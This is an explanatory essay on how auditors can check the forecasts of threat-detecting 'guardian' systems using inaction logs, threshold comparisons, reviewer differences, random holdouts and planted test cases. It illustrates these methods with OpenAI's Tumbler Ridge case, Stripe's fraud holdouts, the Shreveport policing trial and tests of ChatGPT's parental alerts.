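Withholding action at random would show what happens without the guardian, but somebody would have to stand by during attacks that the guardian predicted. An auditor can also gather evidence without deliberately withholding action. Every guardian leaves some of the threats it detects alone, because the forecast falls below the threshold, a human reviewer disagrees or nobody gets to the case in time, and the auditor can later find out how those cases ended.

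### The inaction log

An inaction log lists every case that the guardian flagged and then left alone. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| No-action forecast | 0.29 that the suspect attacks someone within 180 days |
| Reason for leaving the case alone | Below the threshold of 0.30 |
| Who decided | Reviewer 14, assigned at random |
| Information outside the file | Phone call with the suspect's sister |
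| Lesser steps, by anyone | Guardian closed his account; police took no action |
| Outcome after 180 days | No attack found |

The operator has to decide in advance what counts as flagged, for example every case with a forecast above 0.01. If staff choose later which cases to log, they may leave out an embarrassing miss. As in the register, the follow-up period has to match the forecast period.

The auditor has to be able to record an outcome as "unknown". Suppose the auditor follows up 100 people and finds that 4 carried out attacks, 76 hurt nobody and 20 have moved and cannot be traced. Counting the missing 20 as harmless gives a rate of 4 per cent, but the true rate could be from 4 to 24 per cent.

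The most important field in the record is the reason nobody acted, because it affects how well the auditor can use cases the guardian left alone to learn about cases in which it acted.

### Cases just below the threshold

A suspect with a forecast of 0.29 and one with a forecast of 0.31 are probably much alike, but under a threshold of 0.30 the guardian acts only on the second. What the first suspect goes on to do is therefore a reasonable guide to what the second would have done if the guardian had not acted.

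Suppose the guardian left alone 100 cases in which it put the chance of an attack at 28 to 30 per cent. The auditor traced everyone involved and found that 4 of the cases ended in an attack, where the forecasts implied about 29. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, because 4 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 1 and 10 per cent. In the same year the guardian acted on 20 cases that it put at 30 to 32 per cent, and it claims to have averted about six attacks. If those cases resembled the ones just below the threshold, where the rate was 4 per cent, a better estimate is about one.

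This result has little bearing on forecasts of 0.90, which may depend on different evidence. The comparison can't test such forecasts because no case with a forecast that high falls just below the threshold.

The comparison also assumes that only the guardian's response changes at 0.30. It would fail if staff raised a forecast from 0.29 to 0.31 whenever something about a suspect bothered them, since the cases just above 0.30 would then be more dangerous than those just below it. Unusually many forecasts at 0.31 and unusually few at 0.29 would suggest that this was happening.

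Researchers more often use a threshold to measure whether an intervention works, by comparing outcomes on either side of it. Perdomo and colleagues did this in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), using nearly a decade of data from a system that predicts which pupils will drop out. The system labels each pupil as low, moderate or high risk and shows the label to the school. Pupils just above and just below a cut-off have almost the same predicted risk but different labels, so the difference in their graduation rates estimates the effect of the label.

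The system ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but Perdomo and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had no benefit. They also argue that schools could direct help just as efficiently using only information about pupils' schools and districts. A warning label is a much weaker intervention than an arrest, so the small effect is weak evidence about what arrests achieve. But the study shows that forecasts can be accurate without any demonstrable benefit from acting on them.

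Measuring the effect of a guardian's interventions would take far more data than checking its forecasts. If harm follows in 4 per cent of cases just below the threshold and 1 per cent of those just above it, the auditor would need about 420 cases on each side for a good chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many would take 21 years if the guardian made 20 borderline interventions a year.

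### Reviewers who disagree

Suppose a person has to approve each intervention, and the operator assigns cases to reviewers at random. Like strict and lenient judges, some reviewers will approve more interventions than others. Here are two invented reviewers, each with 1,000 cases above the guardian's threshold and an average forecast of 0.40:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions approved | 800 | 600 |
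| Cases left alone | 200 | 400 |
| Harm among cases left alone | 10 | 30 |

Because the cases were assigned at random, both piles should contain about the same number of dangerous suspects. If reviewer B would leave alone every case that A would leave alone, then B left alone 200 cases that A would have acted on, and 20 of those ended in harm. So about 10 per cent of the suspects the reviewers disagree about would go on to do harm. If the guardian's forecasts for those suspects also averaged 0.40, they were four times too high.

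Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used differences between judges to test whether an algorithm would choose better than people, with a method they called contraction. An auditor could apply it to the guardian as follows:

1. Take the 400 cases that reviewer B left alone, all of which have known outcomes.
2. Rank them by the guardian's forecast and pretend that the guardian acted on the top 200.
3. Count how many of the remaining 200 ended in harm.
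4. Compare that number with reviewer A's 10, since A also left 200 cases alone.

If only 4 of the remaining cases ended in harm, the guardian's ranking would have let fewer attacks through than reviewer A did, with the same number of interventions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) reports that algorithms outperformed some judges at reducing reoffending by people on bail when compared using this method. It also describes a study that extended the method to the detention of immigrants.

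Contraction can only test rules that intervene more often than the most lenient reviewer. The auditor can't observe what would have happened without intervention in the 600 cases in which reviewer B approved one, and so can't tell whether 300 interventions would have been enough. An operator can't use a good ranking of the other 400 cases as evidence that those 600 interventions were necessary.

Some researchers fill such gaps by assuming a bad outcome whenever several decision-makers consistently reject a case. This may be sensible for loans, but for a guardian it would mean recording an attack as averted because everybody had believed it was coming. The auditor is trying to find out whether that belief was correct.

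### Information that the file leaves out

An operator that doesn't assign cases at random might offer a simpler comparison between each suspect it arrested and one with a matching file whom it left alone. This comparison is unreliable when the reviewer knew something that the file omits. If a reviewer left one suspect alone after a reassuring call from his sister, and he did no harm in the following months, that is poor evidence of what an arrested suspect with an identical file but no such call would have done.

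The error can be large enough to reverse a ranking. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* describes three models that use electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to predict who will need a stent or bypass. The researchers trained them on patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. Among tested patients, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.740 and 0.770, where 0.50 is guessing. Among untested patients, with serious cardiac events within 30 days as the outcome, it was between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

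The researchers attribute the drop to doctors rarely ordering the test for someone with a normal-looking ECG unless something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with hidden disease, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat a normal-looking one as a bad sign. Part of the drop may instead come from the change of outcome, since a cardiac event is an imperfect stand-in for missed disease. But models trained only on types of heart attack that show on an ECG kept an area of 0.680 to 0.709 in the untested patients, which supports the researchers' explanation.

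A guardian's auditor faces the same danger with the known and unknown outcomes reversed, since the auditor can see outcomes only for the people nobody acted on. A model fitted to the suspects whom reviewers spared could learn that people with alarming files are harmless, because reviewers spare such people only when they have a good reason that isn't in the file.

Random assignment helps because a reviewer's private information then can't affect which cases they receive. But even with random assignment, the auditor needs another assumption to get a single answer for all 1,000 cases. Chen and colleagues give the formula, which for two reviewers is

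(30 − 10) / (400 − 200) = 10 per cent

This is the rate already calculated for the cases on which the reviewers disagree. It applies to every case only if the gap between the reviewers is unrelated to how dangerous the case is, after the auditor accounts for the recorded facts. That is unlikely, because both reviewers will approve the arrest of a man with a finished bomb and will disagree mostly about milder cases. The 10 per cent rate is therefore probably too low for the other cases. Chen and colleagues themselves call the assumptions behind a single answer overly strong.

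The alternative is to report a range. Reviewer B left 400 cases alone, and 30 ended in harm. If none of the other 600 suspects would have caused harm, the rate without intervention is 30 in 1,000. If all of them would have, it is 630 in 1,000. The same calculation for reviewer A gives a range of 10 to 810 in 1,000. Since both reviewers received a random share of the same cases, the true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 3 and 63 per cent. The guardian's average forecast of 0.40 falls within this range, but a forecast of 0.70 would not.

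A very lenient reviewer would narrow the range much more. If reviewer C left 900 of 1,000 cases alone and 110 of those ended in harm, the range would be 11 to 21 per cent, and the forecast of 0.40 would be wrong whatever would have happened in the other 100 cases. The width of the range is the share of cases in which the most lenient reviewer intervened. An operator that dismisses its lenient reviewers for letting attacks through therefore also loses its best evidence about the accuracy of its forecasts.

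### Lapses and the Baxstrom patients

Sometimes a guardian fails to act for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the case is, such as when a server goes down for a weekend, every officer is at a football match, or a court forbids a whole class of interventions. These lapses are valuable because they can include cases with forecasts of 0.90, and, as in a silent trial, even a few such cases would be a serious test.

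Backlogs are harder to interpret, since reviewers usually handle the most alarming cases first and the neglected ones are milder. But some alarming cases still wait too long. A teenager might tell a chatbot the date he plans to attack his school, and a reviewer might not open the conversation until a week after that date. If the day passed quietly, the auditor has an outcome for a threat on which the guardian would normally have acted. The teenager may only have postponed the attack, so the follow-up should continue past the date he named. Operators will be reluctant to record such failures, so an outside body should compare the time of each flag with the time of its review.

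A court order can release a whole group at once. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied Johnnie Baxstrom equal protection of the law by keeping him in a prison hospital after his sentence ended, without the review that the state gave other people before committing them. New York then moved 967 patients from its hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary mental hospitals, which it had considered them too dangerous for.

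The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed these patients for four years (*Careers of the Criminally Insane*, 1974). About 20 per cent assaulted somebody, in hospital or outside, and fewer than 3 per cent went back to a secure hospital. They also followed 98 patients who had left the ordinary hospitals for the community, of whom 14 behaved dangerously. Their best predictor combined a patient's criminal record with being under 50. It flagged 36 of the 98, including 11 of the 14 dangerous ones, so 25 of the patients it flagged did not behave dangerously, even in the group used to build it.

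This was an unusually good test because the order covered patients regardless of what anyone thought of them individually. It is strong evidence that most of the 967 didn't need a secure hospital. It doesn't show what would have happened if the state had released them outright, since most went to another hospital with staff and locked wards. They were also middle-aged on average and had spent years inside, so the results may not apply to younger people. The psychiatrists hadn't stated probabilities, so their calibration can't be scored. If "too dangerous" meant a 20 per cent risk of assault, they were about right, and the disagreement is about how much risk justifies keeping someone in a secure hospital.

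### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, operates something close to a guardian, with modest powers to close a user's account and tell the police. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation that rates the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". At each stage, the company takes no further step in some cases, and an inaction log would cover all of those cases.

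In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some thought the threat might be real and wanted to inform the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the standard for reporting. OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided not to report the case.

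The teenager opened a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on material from her chat history, reports that between June 2025 and February 2026 she repeatedly talked to ChatGPT about building and using firearms, homemade explosives, and fantasies about mass shootings. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. The public learned of the ban from the Wall Street Journal 11 days after the killings.

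OpenAI says the decision followed its rules at the time. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see in June. She also wrote that OpenAI found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it must weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress a police visit can cause when the evidence is weak.

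The letter also describes looser criteria, which OpenAI says it began working on with mental health, behavioural and police experts several months earlier. Staff may now refer a user to the police even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June under these criteria. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

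Critics object both to the decision and to OpenAI's freedom to make it. Canadian privacy law allows companies to report such users but doesn't require it, so each company sets its own threshold (Global News, *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*). Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general says the company refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

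The parties also dispute who made the decision. Families of seven victims sued in April, and people who were present at the shooting filed another 30 complaints in September. The new complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and that public relations played no part. If OpenAI had filled in the "who decided" field of an inaction log in June 2025 and lodged the log with an outside body, the parties would have much less to dispute.

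### What one missed attack can show

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI missed a real threat that its own systems had flagged. No one yet knows whether a referral to police would have prevented the shooting. Financial Express reports that police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms. A warning from OpenAI might have led them to search the house, or only to make another visit that changed nothing.

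The shooting also doesn't show where the threshold should be. That depends on how many other users wrote similar things and hurt nobody, and OpenAI has not published the number. If 50 users wrote such things and one went on to kill, the risk was about 2 per cent, and a police visit to all 50 seems easy to justify. If 5,000 did, the same rule would send the police to 4,999 people who were never going to attack anyone. Some would be novelists, and some would be ill people for whom armed officers at the door are dangerous.

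The statement that OpenAI would refer the account today is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the new criteria. A rule that referred every user who had ever mentioned a gun would also refer this account. The old decision may not even have reflected a bad forecast, because "no credible and imminent planning" isn't a probability and would be compatible with a well-calibrated forecast of 2 per cent.

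OpenAI also can't learn much from the absence of news about the other accounts. It found out what this user had done because the police named her in a case known around the world. If a banned user stabs a neighbour in a country where OpenAI has no contacts, OpenAI may never hear about it, so an auditor would have to record the outcome for most banned users as unknown.

### More than 200 referrals in a quarter

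On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and claimed that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave almost nothing to measure the number against. It didn't give the number of users or conversations the referrals came from, the countries or agencies that received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or the total for any earlier quarter.

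OpenAI supported the claim with links to two news reports. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is innocent and that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The other report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

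The Brazilian referral may well have saved a child's life, but the boy's survival doesn't show whether the father meant what he wrote. The chatbot's missing replies matter too, because a threat the father volunteered would be better evidence of his intentions than one he typed while the chatbot helped him write a story. The dates also pose a problem for OpenAI, because counting back 54 days from 13 August puts the start of the father's detention around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 made from July onwards.

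Two well-chosen cases would prove little about all 200, and nobody can compare the figure with the total from before the new criteria without knowing that earlier total.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). It is supposed to include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't said which figures it will publish. The useful ones would be the number of accounts at each stage (flagged, dismissed, banned, investigated and referred) and, for each group, how many users committed violence within a fixed period and how many OpenAI couldn't trace. The most informative group would be users who were almost referred, like the shooter in June 2025.

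OpenAI could also test its new criteria on old cases. Some accounts that it only banned under the old rule would be referred today, and what their users did next is by now recorded somewhere. If OpenAI has kept the conversations, staff who don't know the outcomes could apply the new criteria to every account banned for violence in, say, the first half of 2025. Police forces could then check the selected users against their records and return only totals, to protect the privacy of people who had done nothing. If the new criteria selected 400 users and 2 of them had gone on to attack someone, OpenAI and its critics would at least have an estimate of the risk, roughly 1 in 200.

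## Withholding action at random and planting test cases

Server failures and other lapses occasionally leave alarming cases untouched, but an auditor can't schedule them. A holdout produces similar evidence on purpose by having the guardian take no action in a randomly chosen share of the cases above its threshold. Because the choice is random, the suspects it leaves alone should be about as dangerous on average as the ones it acts on.

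### Leaving 20 of 200 cases alone

The guardian in the running example acts on 200 threats a year and forecasts, on average, a 0.40 probability of harm if it does not act. If it must leave 20 of these threats alone, chosen at random, about 8 will end in harm if its forecasts are right, but only about 1 if the true rate is 0.05.

Before the year starts, the auditor fixes a rule that four or more harms count in favour of the forecasts and three or fewer count against them. If the true rate is 0.40, the chance of three or fewer harms is 1.6 per cent, and if it is 0.05, the chance of four or more is also 1.6 per cent. One year of holding back in a tenth of cases would therefore distinguish a good guardian from a bad one, which ten years of ordinary records could not do. But telling a true rate of 0.40 from one of 0.30, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way, would take about 240 cases in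 which the guardian holds back, or 12 years.

If the guardian was right, the holdout should lead to about eight harms, all of which the guardian forecast and might have stopped. The auditor can reduce this number by ending the holdout at the fourth harm, since by then the verdict can't change. With a true rate of 0.40, the fourth harm occurs after about ten cases on average, so about four harms occur instead of eight. The reduction is smaller if cases overlap, because the guardian may have already withheld action against several more suspects before the fourth harm occurs.

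The order of events matters:

1. The guardian files its forecast and the action it proposes.
2. Somebody other than the operator draws a random number.
3. If the case falls in the holdout, the guardian does nothing and tells nobody. The police carry on as they would have without it.
4. The auditor follows the case until the forecast period ends, and counts it as part of the holdout even if the police arrest the suspect on their own.

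Dropping the suspects whom the police found on their own would bias the result, because the remaining suspects would be those too quiet to attract attention.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Each spared case also represents similar cases in which the guardian acted. To estimate how many harms would have occurred without any action, the auditor adds up

*Y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ

over all the cases left alone, where *Y*ᵢ is 1 if harm followed case *i* and 0 if it didn't, and *π*ᵢ is the chance that the case had of being left alone. This is inverse-probability weighting. In the holdout *π* is 0.10, so every harm counts ten times, and 8 harms give an estimate of 80. The 9,800 cases below the threshold were certain to be left alone, so their 49 harms count once each. The estimate for a year without the guardian is therefore 129 harms.

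The ordinary record was consistent with any figure from 49 to 249. Eight harms in 20 cases are compatible with a true rate between about 19 and 64 per cent, which narrows the range to 87–177.

The formula also works if *π* varies between cases, as long as it is never zero and someone records it. An operator might want to hold back less often in the worst cases. Suppose 160 of the 200 cases have forecasts of 0.30 and 40 have forecasts of 0.80, and the guardian spares one in ten of the first group and one in twenty of the second. If harm follows in 5 of the 16 milder cases spared and 1 of the 2 severe ones, the estimate is 5 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 70. If harm had followed in both severe cases, the estimate would have been 90. Sparing fewer of the most dangerous suspects saves lives, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on what one or two of them do.

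### Letting suspect payments through

The payments company Stripe has used holdouts to evaluate its fraud detection. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat describes a model that scores each payment and blocks those above 50. As with refused loans, Stripe cannot observe the outcome of a payment it blocks. A model retrained a year later performed much worse than the first, although only the dates of the data had changed. The log no longer contained outcomes for the fraud that the first model had blocked. Manapat had noted in a 2015 abstract that a model trained on such data becomes biased towards the fraud that its predecessor missed.

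The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5 per cent of the payments that the model would block. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above the cut-off of 50, and 5,000 of those go through. If 4,000 of the 5,000 are fraudulent, about 80 per cent of the blocks are correct. Each of the 4,000 counts 20 times, which gives 80,000 frauds above the cut-off. Another 10,000 occur below it, so the model catches about 89 per cent of all fraud. Real fraud is much rarer, at about 1 in 1,000 payments according to Stripe's *How we built it*.

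A better design lets through more of the payments that score just above 50, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 of those that score 100. When Stripe tracked its accuracy over a moving 90-day window, the estimates were unstable because a single payment with a weight of 10,000 could enter or leave the window. Repeated attempts with the same card also aren't independent, so Manapat recommends letting through or blocking a whole checkout session at once. A guardian would similarly have to make one random choice for a whole network of plotters. If it arrested four of them and left the fifth free, the fifth might give up only because of the arrests.

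Manapat's talk is evidence that a company can run a holdout routinely. He imagines a risk team setting a monthly budget for the experiment, such as $10,000 of fraud. Setting such a budget is much easier for stolen money than for injured people.

### Predictive policing in Shreveport

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a randomised trial of crime forecasts. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014), in RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, call it the first published trial of its kind. A statistical model divided each district into squares 400 feet on a side and estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each square over the next month. Three districts sent overtime patrols to the squares where that chance was above 40 per cent, while three control districts sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered.

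The trial ran for seven months. Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by 39.7 crimes per district where police used forecasts and by 23.7 in the control districts. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 53.6, so the result is compatible with effects ranging from roughly 120 fewer crimes per district to 90 more. The districts had averaged more than 300 crimes each in the earlier period, so the trial could have missed a reduction of about a third.

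Six districts were too few to test the forecasts. The police had put four of them in a high-crime group and two in another, then drawn lots within each group, so there were only 12 ways to divide them. Even if the forecasts were worthless, the division most favourable to them would have come up one time in 12.

The districts also used the forecasts differently. Commanders were supposed to agree on tactics at monthly meetings, but these never took place, and the labour devoted to the trial fell by more than 60 per cent over its course. In the first four months, crime in the two districts under one command fell by 35 per cent relative to the controls. This was statistically significant, but it came from an exploratory analysis, and crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by as much at other times in the previous five years. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the trial,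 advises later researchers to have both groups use the same interventions with the same effort, and warns that criminals' reactions to the patrols could change how accurate the forecasts are.

Shreveport's trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, so it couldn't show what would have happened in the flagged squares without extra patrols. In a holdout, the researchers would have picked some of those squares at random to get no extra patrols. They would have had hundreds of units instead of six, but burglars might have moved from patrolled squares to unpatrolled ones.

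### What a perfect experiment leaves open

Suppose a holdout is so large that chance plays no part, and harm follows in 40 per cent of the cases left alone and 10 per cent of the cases acted on. The difference is 30 percentage points, but action may have averted harm in as many as 40 per cent of cases.

The reason is that some actions may provoke the harm they are meant to prevent. Without action, harm occurs in the averted and failed types of case. With action, it occurs in the failed and harmful types. So

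averted + failed = 40 per cent

failed + harmful = 10 per cent

Subtracting the second line from the first gives averted = 30 per cent + harmful. The harmful share can't be negative and can't exceed 10 per cent, so the averted share lies between 30 and 40 per cent. These are the two extremes:

| Type of case | Action never provokes harm | Every harm after action was provoked |
|---|---|---|
| Averted | 30% | 40% |
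| Needless | 60% | 50% |
| Failed | 10% | 0% |
| Harmful | 0% | 10% |

Both columns would produce exactly the same experimental results, however many cases the auditor collected.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If *x* is the guardian acting, *x*′ is the guardian holding back and *y* is a quiet outcome, then in a randomised experiment the probability that the action made the difference between harm and quiet lies between

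max[0, P(*y* | *x*) − P(*y* | *x*′)] and min[P(*y* | *x*), 1 − P(*y* | *x*′)]

Here the lower bound is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and the upper bound is 0.40, the smaller of 0.90 and 0.40. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further data or assumptions. If action never causes harm, the value is exactly 0.30.

Their "probability of necessity" differs slightly because it covers only cases in which the guardian acted and no harm followed. Those are 90 per cent of the acted cases, so dividing both bounds by 0.90 gives 33 to 44 per cent. If the guardian acted 180 times, no harm followed in 162 cases, and it averted harm in 54 to 72 of them. The policy did a lot of good, yet for any one of the 162 people, with no other evidence about him, the intervention was more likely needless than not. Nobody can tell in which cases the guardian averted harm. This is true even in the original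 example, where no harm ever followed an intervention, so the two bounds coincide and the experiment gives the exact share of averted cases.

More detailed records can help. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower bounds by using other recorded facts about each case. Suppose that the police find a precursor in half of the cases above:

| | Harm if left alone | Harm if acted on | Share averted |
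|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor present | 75% | 5% | 70–75% |
| Precursor absent | 5% | 15% | 0–5% |
| All cases | 40% | 10% | 35–40% |

The range for all cases is now half as wide. More usefully, the auditor learns that the guardian's interventions cause more harm than they prevent in cases without the precursor, so it should stop acting in those cases. (The police must be able to check for the precursor before they decide whether to act.) *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds differently, by ruling out possibilities that conflict with what is already known about causes.

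Combining an experiment with ordinary records can be even more informative. In an invented example from Tian and Pearl, researchers assign a drug at random, and 16 in 1,000 people die with it and 14 in 1,000 without it. Outside the experiment, people choose for themselves, and 2 of the 1,000 who take the drug die, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who don't. The experiment implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The people who didn't take it already account for all 28 deaths, so, sampling error aside, both drug-takers who died would have lived without it. The experiment alone might suggest that the drug caused only one in eight of the deaths among people given it.

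A guardian's auditor could use the same subtraction. Suppose a holdout shows that 400 in 1,000 cases end in harm without action. Human reviewers then take over the decisions, act on 500 of the next 1,000 cases, and leave alone 500, of which 50 end in harm. The other 350 harms would have occurred among the 500 cases acted on, so 70 per cent of the cases that the reviewers chose would have ended in harm without action. This works only if the mix of threats stays the same between the two periods. Tian and Pearl make a similar assumption and consider it reasonable for machines and patients but less so for economies, where people constantly respond to events. It is probably less reasonable for plotters too, since they also respond to events.

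### The ethical objection

To run a holdout on suspected bombers, the operator has to let people walk through a station it believes is in danger. These passengers haven't agreed to take part and don't know the experiment exists, whereas volunteers in a medical trial give their consent and mostly bear the risk themselves.

The main reply is that interventions hurt people too. If forecasts of 0.40 are right, 120 of the guardian's 200 arrests each year fall on people who would have done no harm, and if the true rate is 0.05, 190 do. These people didn't consent either, and without a test the arrests could continue indefinitely. This is a good argument for a holdout when the threat is burglary or card fraud, but not when each harm is a stadium bombing that kills 100 people, because the holdout would then lead to an expected 800 deaths if the guardian was right.

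Limited police capacity sometimes removes the dilemma. If the guardian flags 250 suspects with similar forecasts and the police can deal with only 200, they have to leave 50 alone anyway. Choosing those 50 by lot adds no expected harm and makes them a proper holdout.

For the worst threats, withholding action at random would often be uninformative as well as intolerable. If a guardian that acts on a 1 per cent chance of losing a city left 20 such threats alone, there would be an 82 per cent chance that nothing happened, even if its forecasts were right.

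### Experiments that always include some action

An auditor can randomise something less dangerous than inaction, but each substitute needs an assumption that a true holdout doesn't.

The police could arrest some suspects at once and watch others closely for two days before arresting them. If the watched suspects collect detonators or drive to the target, the threat was probably real. This assumes that people who would attack later show signs of it during the delay, but a plotter who has chosen 30 March may do nothing visible on the 2nd and 3rd. Attacks themselves would be too rare to help, since a 0.40 risk spread evenly over 30 days comes to only about 3 per cent in two days. The watchers must also be able to step in before anyone gets hurt.

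A second possibility is to randomise between a milder and a harsher action, such as a visit from a police officer and an arrest. This shows directly whether the milder action would have been enough. If harm follows in 2 per cent of cases either way, arrests prevent no more harm than visits. But the 2 per cent could mean that both actions work very well or that hardly any of the suspects were dangerous. To learn whether any action was needed, the auditor has to assume something about the effect of the visits. The weakest useful assumption is that a visit never provokes an attack. Then, if harm follows 15 per cent of visits, it would have followed at least 15 per cent of the time without any action.

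The operator could also run a full holdout on low-stakes threats and use the results to judge the guardian's forecasts of catastrophes. The auditor would then have to assume that a guardian that is accurate about card fraud is equally accurate about bombs, which is a large assumption because the evidence for the two kinds of threat is so different. The auditor can partly check this. If forecasts of 0.40 come true 38 per cent of the time for card fraud, 30 per cent for burglary and 15 per cent for armed robbery, nobody should trust a forecast of 0.40 for a bombing.

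### Planted cases

An auditor could also invent a suspect, such as a fictitious man with bank records, messages and a rented garage, and enter him into the guardian's ordinary stream of data. Because the auditor wrote the story, they know Y(0), the outcome without intervention, even if the guardian acts. The auditor can use harmless test cases to measure how often the guardian raises false alarms, and cases that imitate real plots to measure how often it misses them.

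A harmless test case has to contain a clue to its harmlessness that a careful guardian would notice, such as a licence for the chemicals. If the file is indistinguishable from a real bomber's, acting on it is reasonable and the auditor learns nothing from the test. The auditor also has to stop the exercise before armed police raid an actor's home, and remove the test cases from the guardian's log so that it doesn't learn from fictitious data.

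An auditor can't tell from planted cases alone how many of the guardian's real interventions are needless, because the auditor decides how many of the planted cases are dangerous. Suppose a guardian acts on 90 per cent of dangerous planted cases and 2 per cent of harmless ones, and does the same with real cases. If 1 in 10 real cases is dangerous, 83 per cent of its real interventions are necessary. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, about 4 per cent are necessary. The test results would be the same in both situations, so the auditor would need a holdout or some other evidence to tell which one applies.

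### The test of ChatGPT's parental alerts

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to conversations about suicide, self-harm, violence or eating disorders. OpenAI told Engadget (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*) that employees review all flagged content before a parent is alerted, and that it aims to send the alert within an hour. The system is therefore a guardian that can intervene only by telling someone.

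The campaign group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's parental alerts and published the results on 7 October in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before starting. They played four invented teenagers, including a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts and a 17-year-old with an eating disorder, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but none of the accounts produced an alert.

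Longer tests on other accounts produced four:

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days | Within an hour |

Common Sense Media concluded that alerts appear to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a disclosure is.

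OpenAI disputes the test. It says that linking two accounts can take several hours, partly because it checks that the adult really is the parent (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). Most of the conversations may therefore have ended before alerts were active. If so, OpenAI told Marketplace, the tests "would not establish whether parental safety notifications work as designed" (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than the roughly three hours OpenAI specified, and that none of them produced timely alerts (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*). OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after reviewing a draft of the findings.

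OpenAI's objection is reasonable for the accounts linked too recently, but it doesn't explain the others. The strength of the evidence from those depends on how many there were. If five accounts had been linked long enough and none triggered an alert, the true chance of an alert in such conversations could still be as high as 45 per cent. With 12 accounts, it could be as high as 22 per cent.

The conclusion about account history is weaker. The accounts that produced alerts after the launch had weeks of history, but they were also paid, while those that produced none were free, new and recently linked. A better test would be to link all the accounts, wait a day, and then hold the same conversation on new accounts and on accounts with weeks of ordinary homework questions. Both sides also have interests here. Common Sense Media sponsored a California law that will require parental alerts from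 July 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation partly funds Common Sense Media's testing institute, according to Engadget.

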